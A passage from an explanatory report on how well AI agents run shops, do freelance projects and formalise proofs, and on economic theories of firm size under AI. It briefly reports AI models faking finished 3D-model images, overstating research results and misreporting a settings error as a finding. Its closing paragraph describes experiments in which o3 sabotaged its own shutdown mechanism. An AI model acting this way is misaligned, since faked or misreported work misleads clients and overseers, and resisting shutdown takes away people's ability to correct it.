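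The second phase is therefore good evidence that an agent can run a small shop at a profit among fairly friendly customers. It is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because Anthropic kept changing the set-up and the improvement came from new models, tools and rules together.

### Andon Market

On April 10, 2026, Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna had to decide what kind of shop to run, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes stock that included board games, tote bags and a handful of books about AI.

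In each of Andon Labs' operations, a lead agent acts as chief executive, and agents under it handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics, according to Fortune (2026). In the company's café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Luna also hired two full-time workers for the shop. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), they greet customers and restock the shelves, while Luna handles pricing, stock and supplier relations.

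Luna's early mistakes were ones a new human manager might make. It mixed up the staff schedule, left the shop window empty, and bought far too many candles and toilet seat covers. It also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely.

People did more in this trial than the phrase "AI-run store" implies. Andon Labs supplied the capital and is the legal employer of both workers. It also guarantees their pay, even if the store has a bad quarter under Luna, so their pay is more secure than it would be in most new shops. Luna makes management decisions but doesn't bear an owner's financial risk.

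Another of Andon Labs' agents, Mona, had made 44,000 Swedish kronor (less than $5,000) in sales and closed some business deals, according to Distill Intelligence. It lost money on one event in exchange for publicity. That may have been shrewd or another case of eagerness to please, and sales figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Paid freelance work

A freelancer's job is narrower than a shopkeeper's, because the customer has already decided what to buy. The Remote Labor Index, from the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how often agents can complete freelance projects. It contains 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9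 hours.

The agent receives the customer's written brief and files and must return finished work. Human evaluators then compare that work with what the professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. An agent gets no credit for finishing nine tenths of a building plan, which is fair because the client could not build from it.

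| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some reports give the July figure as 16.1%, because American export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. Even if the model had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 notes in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the 15.8% figure, along with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

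Part of the July gain came from better organisation. The testers added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other two models up to $50, so comparing Fable 5 with the others is not quite fair. Even the $150 limit was only a quarter of the average project's price of $600.

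The Center for AI Safety also tested whether AI could replace the human evaluators and found that it could not. Automated judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. Judging the work required much the same skills as doing it. In one 3D modelling project, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a finished model, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

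Four months later, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, according to results Anthropic released with the new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the gain large and important, and takes it as proof that the model can do previously impossible tasks. That seems right. In October 2025, the most common reason for failure was work below a professional standard, and many deliveries were incomplete or would not open. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months means a large share of these problems is gone.

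A client who sent Fable 5.2 ten such projects would get about four that were good enough, and would have to check all ten to find them. The index also leaves out most of what makes freelancing a business, such as winning the contract, agreeing a fee, asking the client what the brief means and chasing unpaid invoices. Converting the score into the output of a large company would require the same corrections for price and checking that apply to working hours.

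### Proofs by the million lines

The strongest results come from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians took months to verify it. A computer can check such a proof only after someone rewrites it in a language such as Lean, spelling out every step, including those a mathematician would skip. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to do this since 2024, and people expected it to take years.

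In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a proof in Lean. According to Anthropic, they proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. At 13 million lines of code, the proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, on which it builds. No human team has produced anything on that scale in Lean, though length is a poor measure of mathematical work because AI-written proofs can be long-winded.

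The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, put them on a platform called Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The process worked roughly like this:

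1. Agents wrote down statements that would together lead to the theorem, and checked one another's.
2. The platform recorded which statements depended on which others, with a description of each in ordinary language.
3. An agent looked at this map, picked a statement without a proof, and tried to prove it.
4. Lean accepted or rejected the proof. If Lean accepted it, every other agent could build on the result.

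This arrangement makes an agent's poor memory much less harmful. If an agent forgets what it was doing, the map still shows what work remains, and another agent can take over. The agents also did not have to trust each other, because Lean rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it.

People helped little once the run had started. Anthropic explains in its technical account that they commented on priorities and offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. A typical instruction from Peng was "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Before the run, though, people had supplied nearly all of its direction. Wiles had found the proof, three other mathematicians had written the simplified version that the agents followed, and Peng's group had designed the platform.

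The agents produced about six billion tokens of output. At Anthropic's current price for Fable 5.2, $40 per million tokens, that output would cost about $240,000, not counting the text the agents read. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 later formalised the proof in 30 hours. Smaller groups can do useful work too. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions and the same platform to have agents formalise a well-known theorem about sums of three primes, which took three days.

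In October 2026 Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced an even larger project: a computer-checked version of the proof that mathematicians have found all the finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of symmetry, somewhat as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. About a hundred people wrote the original proof over several decades, and it runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

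These projects suit agents so well because a person has to check very little. A wrongly stated theorem in the middle of the Fermat proof does no lasting harm, because either nobody can prove it or it doesn't help with the next step. Only the final statement has to mean what people think it means, and for Fermat that statement is one line long. The classification of simple groups takes more care because its statement must define every family on the list, plus 26 exceptional groups.

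Software offers a weaker version of the same advantage. Early in 2026, 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a working compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* describes how the agents assigned themselves tasks and used test results to decide what to do next. When they tried to compile Linux, a large operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents did no better than one. The researcher in charge got them moving again by using an existing compiler as a reference, which let each agent look for faults in a different part of the code.

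### Research without a known answer

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether agents could invent a new method, rather than work from an existing argument as they do when formalising a proof. It asked models to devise a way of training AI that would perform as well as a recent human invention they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully match it.

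Epoch AI also tests models on its own everyday work. When one of its researchers tried to automate his job in February 2026, the AI failed every task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that by October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

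Such work needs an expert reader to catch mistakes. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The write-up would have looked reasonable to anyone who did not check the settings.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. But it could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in the office. Hong (2026) found that the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in November.

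### How far checking explains the results

Groups of agents already do the work of a large team when a computer can check each step at almost no cost. They do much worse when they have to make judgments about customers, suppliers, money or an open-ended goal. Business and research tasks take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. The number of hours a project takes a person predicts well whether an agent will fail it in programming, but not on the Remote Labor Index.

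A clear score is not enough to close the gap. In Vending-Bench, agents can check their score, a bank balance, on any simulated day, yet models still earned a fraction of what was possible. Epoch AI's research test also gave agents a numerical target. Lean also checks each small step before anything depends on it, and a wrong step wastes only the tokens used to write it. Luna had no equivalent way to check an order for candles before placing it. In research, each test of a training method costs money and may give a noisy result.

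The same is true of Ana and Ben's translation bureau. A program can check in seconds whether "valve" is translated the same way on all 600 pages of a manual. But if an agent gives the pump manufacturer a large discount to win its loyalty, Ana and Ben may have to wait two years to learn whether that was wise, and even then they won't know what would have happened without it.

The newest results fit this pattern less well than those of a year ago. Recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, produced new mathematics, as Anthropic points out. Claude appears to test its ideas for new results by writing parts of the proof in Lean. So AI can help find new approaches as well as follow known ones, at least where Lean can confirm the steps. Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with the pattern, because no computer can check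 whether a client would accept an animation or a floor plan. Agents are evidently getting better at work that only a person can judge. Yet Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on two benchmarks where a judge rates the finished work, as Mowshowitz notes, so an advantage on difficult technical problems does not carry over to every kind of work.

Two explanations for why checking matters so much lead to different forecasts. The first is that developers train models heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, so the models may have had more practice at mathematics and code than at running a shop. If that is the main reason, more training in realistic simulated businesses should narrow the gap, and progress on the Remote Labor Index suggests that something like this is happening. The second is that agents make mistakes in every kind of work, and Lean catches the ones in proofs, but shops have no equivalent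 check. Project Vend supports this explanation, since making Claudius look up a price before quoting it helped more than giving it a boss. If it is right, better models will still need someone or something to catch their errors, which will remain expensive wherever a mistake takes months to show.

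## Why firms have limits to their size, and what AI agents change

Businesses pay to check work, give instructions, agree prices and settle disputes. Economists explain the size of firms by comparing what these activities cost inside a company with what they cost on the market. AI agents could lower both costs, so some writers expect companies larger than any that exist today, while others expect many more companies with only a few people.

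### Coase's argument

Economists in the 1930s usually described an economy coordinated by prices. If one trade pays more than another, workers move to it without anyone directing them. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase pointed out that workers within a company usually change departments because a manager tells them to. If prices coordinate production so well, it is puzzling that managers exist.

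Coase answered that using the market costs money. A buyer has to find out what others charge and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. These transaction costs, as economists now call them, also include checking what the seller delivers and enforcing the deal. A firm avoids many of them by replacing a long series of contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow instructions, within limits, in return for a wage. The employer settles the details later. This helps most when the buyer cannot yet say what the work will be. On Monday, Ana may not know whether Thursday's job will be a Polish manual or a correction to a Spanish one, but she can assign either to a staff translator when it arrives.

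The American economist Frank Knight had argued instead that firms exist because of uncertainty. He thought confident people guarantee others a wage in return for the right to direct their work. Coase objected that somebody with good judgment can simply sell it as advice. The objection also applies to AI. If a model predicts demand better than any manager, its developer can sell the predictions without having the model run a company.

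Directing people can save money, but Coase gave three reasons why one firm doesn't take over the whole economy. Each additional transaction tends to cost more to organise than the last, especially when the work is spread over many places or differs in kind. Managers with more to oversee make more mistakes about where to use people and machines. Some inputs become more expensive, for example because people who like independence want extra pay to work in a large company. A firm therefore takes in a transaction as long as organising it inside costs less than carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

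Governments can move this boundary without meaning to. Coase's example was a sales tax. It applies when a firm buys from a supplier but not when the firm does the same work in-house, so it makes firms larger. A licence requirement that applied only when agents of different companies dealt with each other would have a similar effect.

### What later economists added

Later economists explained in more detail why organising work gets harder as a firm grows. Hadfield and Koh list seven overlapping explanations. The ones about monitoring, ownership, knowledge and bureaucracy matter most for AI agents.

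Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that when several people produce something together, nobody can easily tell who contributed what, so each of them can do a little less without anyone noticing. If eight translators deliver a manual late, their manager may not know which of them was slow. Somebody has to monitor the work, and they will do it more carefully if they keep whatever money is left after costs. But monitoring 800 translators takes many supervisors, and someone has to monitor the supervisors too.

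Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart started from the fact that no contract covers everything. Whoever owns an asset decides what happens to it in the cases the contract leaves out, and this affects who is willing to invest. Suppose the bureau spends €50,000 on a glossary that is useful only for one pump manufacturer. The manufacturer can then demand a lower price, which economists call hold-up. If the manufacturer bought the bureau, it would no longer have an outside supplier to pressure, but Ana would become an employee with less reason to improve the glossary. Oliver Williamson had already identified three attributes of a transaction that make it attractive to bring the work inside the firm. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) lists them as investments specialised to that transaction, difficulty in specifying and monitoring the contract, and frequent repetition.

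Knowledge limits a firm's growth because much of it is hard to pass on. Hadfield and Koh quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we "know more than we can tell". An experienced translator may sense that an engineer has made a mistake in the original text without being able to write down how they know. A firm that wants to double in size cannot copy that translator, so it has to spend years training new ones or expand into fields where it has nobody with such experience.

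Bureaucracy weakens control from the top. In a 1967 model described in *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026), Williamson assumed that each layer of management passes on only a fraction of what the layer above intended. If the fraction is 90%, about 59% of the original intention is left after five layers, and if it is 99%, about 95% is left. Middle managers may also hide information from the owner, since Jean Tirole showed in 1986 how supervisors and the people they supervise can gain by doing so together.

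### A model of the boundary

Suppose a firm can buy each of its transactions on the market for m euros. Organising the nth transaction inside costs c + kn euros, where c is the basic cost and k is the amount by which the cost rises with every transaction the firm takes in. The number k stands for all the difficulties of size, such as monitoring and bureaucracy. The firm stops growing when the next transaction costs the same inside and outside:

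m = c + kn, so n = (m − c)/k

With m = 10, c = 2 and k = 0.01, the firm stops expanding at 800 transactions. The 100th transaction costs €3 inside the firm, which is €7 less than on the market, while the 800th costs €10, the same as on the market. The total saving compared with buying everything on the market is (m − c)²/2k, or €3,200.

| What AI makes cheaper | m | c | k | Boundary | Total saving |
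|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 | 0.01 | 800 | €3,200 |
| Managing a large firm | 10 | 2 | 0.001 | 8,000 | €32,000 |
| Using the market | 3 | 2 | 0.01 | 100 | €50 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | €500 |

AI that only helps managers makes the firm ten times as large, and AI that only helps buyers shrinks it to an eighth of its size. When AI does both, k falls tenfold and the gap between m and c falls eightfold, so the firm grows by a quarter. If the market cost had fallen to €2.50 instead of €3, the firm would have shrunk to 500 transactions, and at €2 there would be no reason to have a firm.

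In the bottom row, the firm is larger than it was before AI, but it saves its owners only €500 compared with buying everything (last column). The owners would lose little if it broke up, so a small change in the law or in the price of computing might be enough to split it.

Coase recognized that the telephone, too, could make firms larger or smaller. His main text lists it among the changes that tend to make firms larger, since it helps managers direct people at a distance. A note adds that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work within a firm and the cost of using the market, and that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the second cost more than the first. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether AI agents will make firms larger or smaller. Answering that question requires arguments or, preferably, measurements to show which cost falls more.

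### The case for giant firms

Hadfield and Koh suggest that the obstacles to firms' growth come from human limitations that AI agents do not share. AI agents can pass on and process information almost instantly, much faster than people can talk and read. Most people would rather not work, so firms have to monitor or reward them, but a developer can in principle train an agent with no tendency to shirk. A company that finds a better way to do a job can also give that method to every copy of its agent at once.

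Copying matters most when agents also learn. Suppose the bureau's agents translate 10,000 manuals and customers correct some of the sentences. The corrections become training data, next year's agents translate better, and the bureau wins more customers, who supply more corrections. Hadfield and Koh call this an automation feedback loop. They expect it to be stronger than the familiar advantage of more data for predictions, which tends to shrink as the data accumulate. If costs keep falling with output, the largest producer has the lowest costs, and rivals find it hard to catch up.

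But the loop helps a company only if it is allowed to learn from the data. The major developers' terms exclude business customers' data from training by default, as Hydari and Muzaffar note in *Going Headless?* (2026), an article on companies that sell specialised AI. A bureau that rents its agents may therefore find that neither it nor the developer can train on the corrections unless it negotiates the right to.

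AI could also lead firms to expand into unrelated industries. In *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) built a model to explain the internet conglomerates of the past twenty years. Each firm holds some scarce capabilities, which make it competitive in certain markets. Firms can merge, split or acquire capabilities that nobody holds, and an arrangement of firms is stable if none of these moves would be profitable. Chen and colleagues find an upper and a lower limit on the size of the largest firm in a stable arrangement. Both limits rise abruptly as more markets come to value the same capabilities. Once the lower limit has risen, every stable arrangement contains at least one very large firm.

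Hadfield and Koh apply the model to AI. If an agent that is good at translating manuals is also good at insurance claims and tax returns, those markets value the same capability. If AI also makes it cheap to maintain many capabilities in one firm, an economy of specialised firms could turn quite suddenly into one with a few conglomerates, so gradual trends in firm size may not give reliable warning. But the model cannot establish that AI will lead markets to value the same capabilities, only what would happen if they did.

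*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the argument by describing companies whose workers and managers are all AGIs. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive. The copies would write strategy, review code and answer customers, all with the same aims. A central AI would absorb what they learned, so it would know far more about the company than any human chief executive can. A company could also copy a whole team that had succeeded once and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

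Patel does not think one company would inevitably take over everything. A planner inside a company needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide. A company that grows too large may also drift away from what customers want. Patel was 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

The essay's weakest claim is that a company of copies would have no conflict between what its workers want and what is good for the company. Patel makes an exception only for shareholders, who would find it harder to supervise a management that knows everything about the business when they know no more than they do now. But copies may well agree with one another and still be wrong about what the owners want, as Claudius and its AI boss were about discounts. Agents have also faked finished work, and somebody has to catch this even if they weren't avoiding effort as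 a lazy employee would.

People in companies also cooperate through informal understandings. A colleague who stays late to help can expect the favour back because both will still be there next year. Hadfield and Koh point out that such arrangements depend on shared norms and usually on payment, while developers typically train agents for narrow goals. They mention an experiment in which artificial agents cooperated better once they could write formal contracts. If agents in the same company need contracts to work together, some of the costs that Coase found in the market will reappear inside the firm.

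Patel also applies only half of Coase's argument. Patel argues that firms will grow because AI will lower their internal costs (the second row of the table), but says little about what happens when the same agents make it cheaper to buy from others.

### The case for smaller firms

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, addresses that half of the argument. They observe that transaction costs consist largely of human labour spent learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. Agents may soon do all of this at very low cost. If the bureau needs a proofreader for one chapter on pumps, an agent could ask sixty of them for quotes at once, compare samples of their work, agree a price and follow up if the chapter is late. Ana would no longer need to keep a proofreader on staff just to avoid the trouble of finding one.

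Shahidi and colleagues expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but they do not commit to predicting that firms will get smaller. They also expect new problems. When asking for a quote takes no effort, every proofreader may receive thousands of requests, and sellers have more reason to obscure their prices. An agent also needs information about what its principal wants. This is easier to specify for someone selling a house, who mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, than for a buyer, who cares about dozens of things, from the commute to the neighbours. Agents can therefore take over simple purchases long before they can choose a business partner.

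Klein and Wieczorek go further and predict a "headless firm" shaped like an hourglass. At the top, a user tells an AI system what they want. At the bottom, many specialised agents from different companies compete to do the work. Between them is a thin layer of shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published to give AI models a uniform way to connect to outside tools. This layer passes on the request, enforces the rules and checks the result, but does not specify how the agents do the work.

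The argument depends on how many connections such a system needs. If 20 suppliers each have to work directly with all the others, somebody has to maintain 190 connections, and a 21st supplier adds 20 more. If each supplier connects only to a common standard, 20 connections are enough and the 21st adds one. Klein and Wieczorek argue that the expense of maintaining direct connections used to make it uneconomic to split software among many providers, while a firm that did everything itself avoided that expense.

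Checking is the harder part. In their model, checking a task that involves w suppliers costs

b·w^γ + d·q·w²

The first term covers checks on each supplier's own work. Their cost per supplier falls as suppliers are added if the same tests can be reused (γ is below 1). The second covers checks that the pieces fit together, and q measures how much the pieces depend on one another. If b = d = 1, γ = 0.5 and q is only 0.05, checking costs 2.8 with 4 suppliers and 16.8 with 16, of which 12.8 comes from checking the fit. If the pieces were independent (q = 0), the cost would only have doubled, from 2 to 4.

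Klein and Wieczorek expect the headless firm to work for research, analysis and writing, where people can review the output and undo mistakes, but not for a bank's core ledger. Translating a manual falls in between, because different agents can translate different chapters but must use the same terms.

They also expect cheaper markets to matter more than cheaper management in law, medicine and software, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. A specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients, while a company that does its own legal work has to bear it alone. They therefore predict that AI will split these industries into small firms. In logistics and manufacturing, where knowledge changes more slowly, they expect AI to help managers more, so that firms grow and the industries consolidate.

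That prediction is more careful than the name "headless firm" suggests, but there is little evidence for it. Klein and Wieczorek assume that γ is below 1 and have not tested their prediction against data on firm sizes. They also founded a company that builds infrastructure for such agents. Even if they are right, a few giant companies would run the middle layer of their hourglass. They worry that such a company could use its control over identity, prices and the choice of supplier to charge everyone else.

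The two camps disagree most about whether skill in one field carries over to others. Klein and Wieczorek cite research in which training one model on very different tasks made it worse at some of them, which would favour specialists. Hadfield and Koh's conglomerates depend on skill carrying over. The recent record favours Hadfield and Koh on this point, since the same general-purpose model, Fable 5.2, leads on freelance projects and can formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But the giant firm that results may be the model's developer rather than a firm that uses it. If anyone can rent the model, a two-person bureau gets the same skill as a conglomerate, and the two differ in what they know about their own customers.

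### What lawyers have done so far

Legal work offers an early test, because companies can either hire their own lawyers or pay a law firm. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model this choice much as Coase would. A company hires its own lawyers if it has at least q* pieces of work a year, where

q* = F/(p − c)

Here F is the yearly cost of keeping the expertise in-house, p is the price an outside lawyer charges per piece of work, and c is the cost per piece in-house. Suppose outside lawyers charge €400 to review a contract, while a company's own lawyers cost €60,000 a year plus €100 per contract. The company needs 200 contracts a year to make its own lawyers worthwhile. If AI cuts the yearly cost to €30,000 and the cost per contract to €50, the threshold drops to 86. But if outside lawyers also use AI and lower their price to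 €200, the threshold returns to 200.

The American data look rather like that last case. The share of privately employed lawyers working outside the legal-services industry was about 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. Zhang and colleagues find no clear shift towards client companies after 2022. Work seems to have moved between law firms instead. In 2025 the largest firms increased revenue by 13% while billing almost the same number of hours, and demand grew faster at cheaper firms. Much of this movement began before generative AI.

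By contrast, private individuals began representing themselves more often. In federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise was 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. Some of these people would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and others would not have gone to court at all.

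The employment figures are weak evidence about agents because they end in 2024, before companies could buy agents that work for hours at a time. A legal department may also use AI to do more work with the same number of people, which would not show up in a count of lawyers. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, suggest unreliability as one possible reason for the lack of change. In October 2026, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in one test of legal agents. The figures do show that two years of much cheaper drafting did not noticeably move the boundary between companies and law firms.

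### Checking the work and standing behind it

Even when an AI agent is reliable, a company still has to decide who is responsible for the result. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that this can keep work inside a firm even after the technical reasons for keeping it there have gone. They distinguish where a user requests and receives work from where somebody reviews it, keeps the evidence and signs. AI agents can easily move the requesting and receiving to another company, but whether the other tasks can move too depends on how much it costs to check the work and whether the supplier can take over responsibility for it.

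The bureau's manuals contain both kinds of work. A list of part numbers is easy to check against the original, and a supplier can promise a refund for errors, so Ana can buy the list from whichever agent is cheapest. Only someone who understands the machine can check the safety instructions, and the pump manufacturer will blame the bureau for any mistakes. Ana may let an outside agent draft them, but she will want to control the review, the records and the final signature. Hydari and Muzaffar expect many companies to split their work this way.

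In some professions, people who buy work elsewhere save the cost of doing it but remain responsible for it, even if it has been checked. A lawyer who files a brief is responsible for it even if a program has confirmed every citation. A doctor who follows an AI system's recommendation is also responsible for that decision.

Hydari and Muzaffar also describe a cost that AI agents add, which they call rule debt. Suppose Ana tells an agent to give a 10% discount to any customer who complains twice, and Ben tells another agent never to go below the list price. Each instruction is now company policy, but it exists only in a prompt, and nobody owns it, tests it or checks it against the others. A bureau with two owners can resolve this in a short conversation, but a company with 10,000 such instructions has a new kind of bureaucracy, which would raise k in the model.

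Klein and Wieczorek put a price on responsibility by defining the cost of a job as the cost of computing plus the expected loss from errors, which is the loss from an error multiplied by its probability. Suppose a wrong safety instruction would cause €2 million of damage, the chance of one is 1 in 10,000, and the computing costs €2. The job then costs €202, of which €200 is expected loss. Making computing ten times cheaper saves only €1.80. But if better models or checks cut the chance of an error to one in a million, the expected loss falls to €2, so Klein and Wieczorek overstate their case when they call it a permanent floor under the cost of AI work.

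Who should check work last depends on error rates. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each person or agent in a chain may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. When the right decision is known and only its execution can go wrong, the best order depends on the ratio of the first probability to the second, and whoever has the highest ratio should go last. A human reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and introduces one in 2% of cases has a ratio of 30. An agent that corrects 80% but introduces one in 10% of cases has a ratio of 8, so the human should check last. If the agent introduced errors in only 1% of cases, its ratio would be 80 and it should go last. A company might still want a person to sign off, because a customer or a court needs someone to hold responsible.

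These limits can therefore change. Hydari and Muzaffar give the example of automated investment advice, which operated under existing rules for registered advisers while American regulators clarified what they expected of it. Insurance and independent certification could likewise let a supplier take over responsibility that now stays with the buyer. They support their theory with examples like this one and give no data on how companies have divided their work.

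Responsibility explains why some work stays inside a firm, but it does not require the firm to be large. Klein and Wieczorek predict "trust boutiques", small companies that leave the work to agents and charge for taking responsibility for it. The bureau could become one, with no translators of its own, and still charge the pump manufacturer for signing off on translations, provided that it could pay if something went wrong.

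### What agents can replace

Coase concluded that a firm consists of the relationships that arise when somebody directs how resources are used. By that definition, the bureau does not shrink when Ana and Ben replace their eight employees with agents. They still direct the translation of as many manuals, even though their payroll is zero and their value added, at the new prices, has fallen by 90%. A company could grow enormously in Coase's sense while looking small by headcount and value added.

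It is less clear whether the agents are inside the firm. Ana rents them from a developer, which is a market purchase. But she also gives them general instructions and fills in the details later, which Coase considered the mark of an employee. Coase wrote that no sharp line separates a firm from a market contract, because the amount of direction can vary.

A group of agents can take over much of a firm's internal organisation, including dividing up work, passing on instructions and monitoring the results. They do not replace the people who own the firm or the company that signs its contracts. In 2025 the consultancy BCG found that no company was yet run entirely by AI. It expected people to still found such companies, set their mission and sign for them, because no country recognised AI systems as legal persons. The fictional scenario *Looking back from 2041* describes many companies that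 have a human board of directors but almost no human managers.

Ownership may matter more once agents do the work. A single developer can double the price of all the bureau's agents overnight, whereas eight translators are unlikely to resign on the same day. If Ana has spent two years fitting her glossaries and checks to that developer's system, she faces the same hold-up problem that the pump manufacturer could have caused. She can protect the bureau by keeping the glossaries in a form that other developers' agents can read, and by making sure the contract says she owns them.

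## Whether AI agents act as economic theory says firms do

Textbook economics treats a firm as a single actor that maximises profit for its owners. Real firms fit this description only loosely, since their managers disagree and sometimes put perks such as a grander office ahead of the owners' profit. Economists keep the description because it predicts fairly well what firms do when a price or a tax changes. The same predictions would work for AI agents only if the agents fit the description about as well as firms do.

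### What counts as one actor

Suppose Ana rents a model to set the bureau's prices, and a rival rents the same model to set its own. There is one actor if we count models, at least two if we count running copies, and exactly two if we count businesses, with the software only a tool each one uses.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises a similar, long-running argument among philosophers about corporations. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules combine the acts of many people into decisions of its own. Manuel Velasquez replied that every action starts with some member, and that we merely treat the corporation as if it had intentions.

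Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, defends the view that some groups are agents. In an October 2026 interview, published as *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), he said that an agent must have a representation of its surroundings, goals, and the capacity to act on those surroundings in pursuit of the goals. A crowd moving through a public space is not an agent, whatever patterns it forms, but a suitably organised company can be. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* treats both companies and AI systems as non-human agents with goals. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025), the test for intentional agency is whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent, whatever it is made of.

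By these conditions, the dozens of Claude agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem look like one agent. Their shared map of statements represented the state of the work, they had one goal, and they acted by writing proofs. The group arguably meets them more clearly than its members do, since the members kept losing track of what they were doing. The two pricing copies do not form one agent because, although their software is identical, they have no shared picture of the two businesses and no shared goal.

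A group can work well together without being an agent. List describes a study in which Nicholas Miller combined students' multiple-choice exams into an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer. This student did much better than the average real one, but had no goals.

A group of AI agents can also develop a tendency that none of its members has. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The population sometimes came to favour one name strongly, even though no agent did so when tested alone. So testing each agent separately would not reveal everything a group will do, even when the group has no goal of its own.

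*How to Count AIs* proposes using goals to decide where one AI ends and another begins, and illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either gets her way, they will arrange for one to take the blame while the other carries on. A court would have to treat them as two people in the first case and as one in the second. This is difficult to apply to AI because nobody can yet read a model's goals from its billions of numerical weights, and its behaviour is an unreliable guide to them.

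There is a little evidence about what current models treat as themselves. *How to Count AIs* cites 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said no other copy existed. This suggests that some models take the existence of other copies into account, though a change of wording can affect a language model for many reasons.

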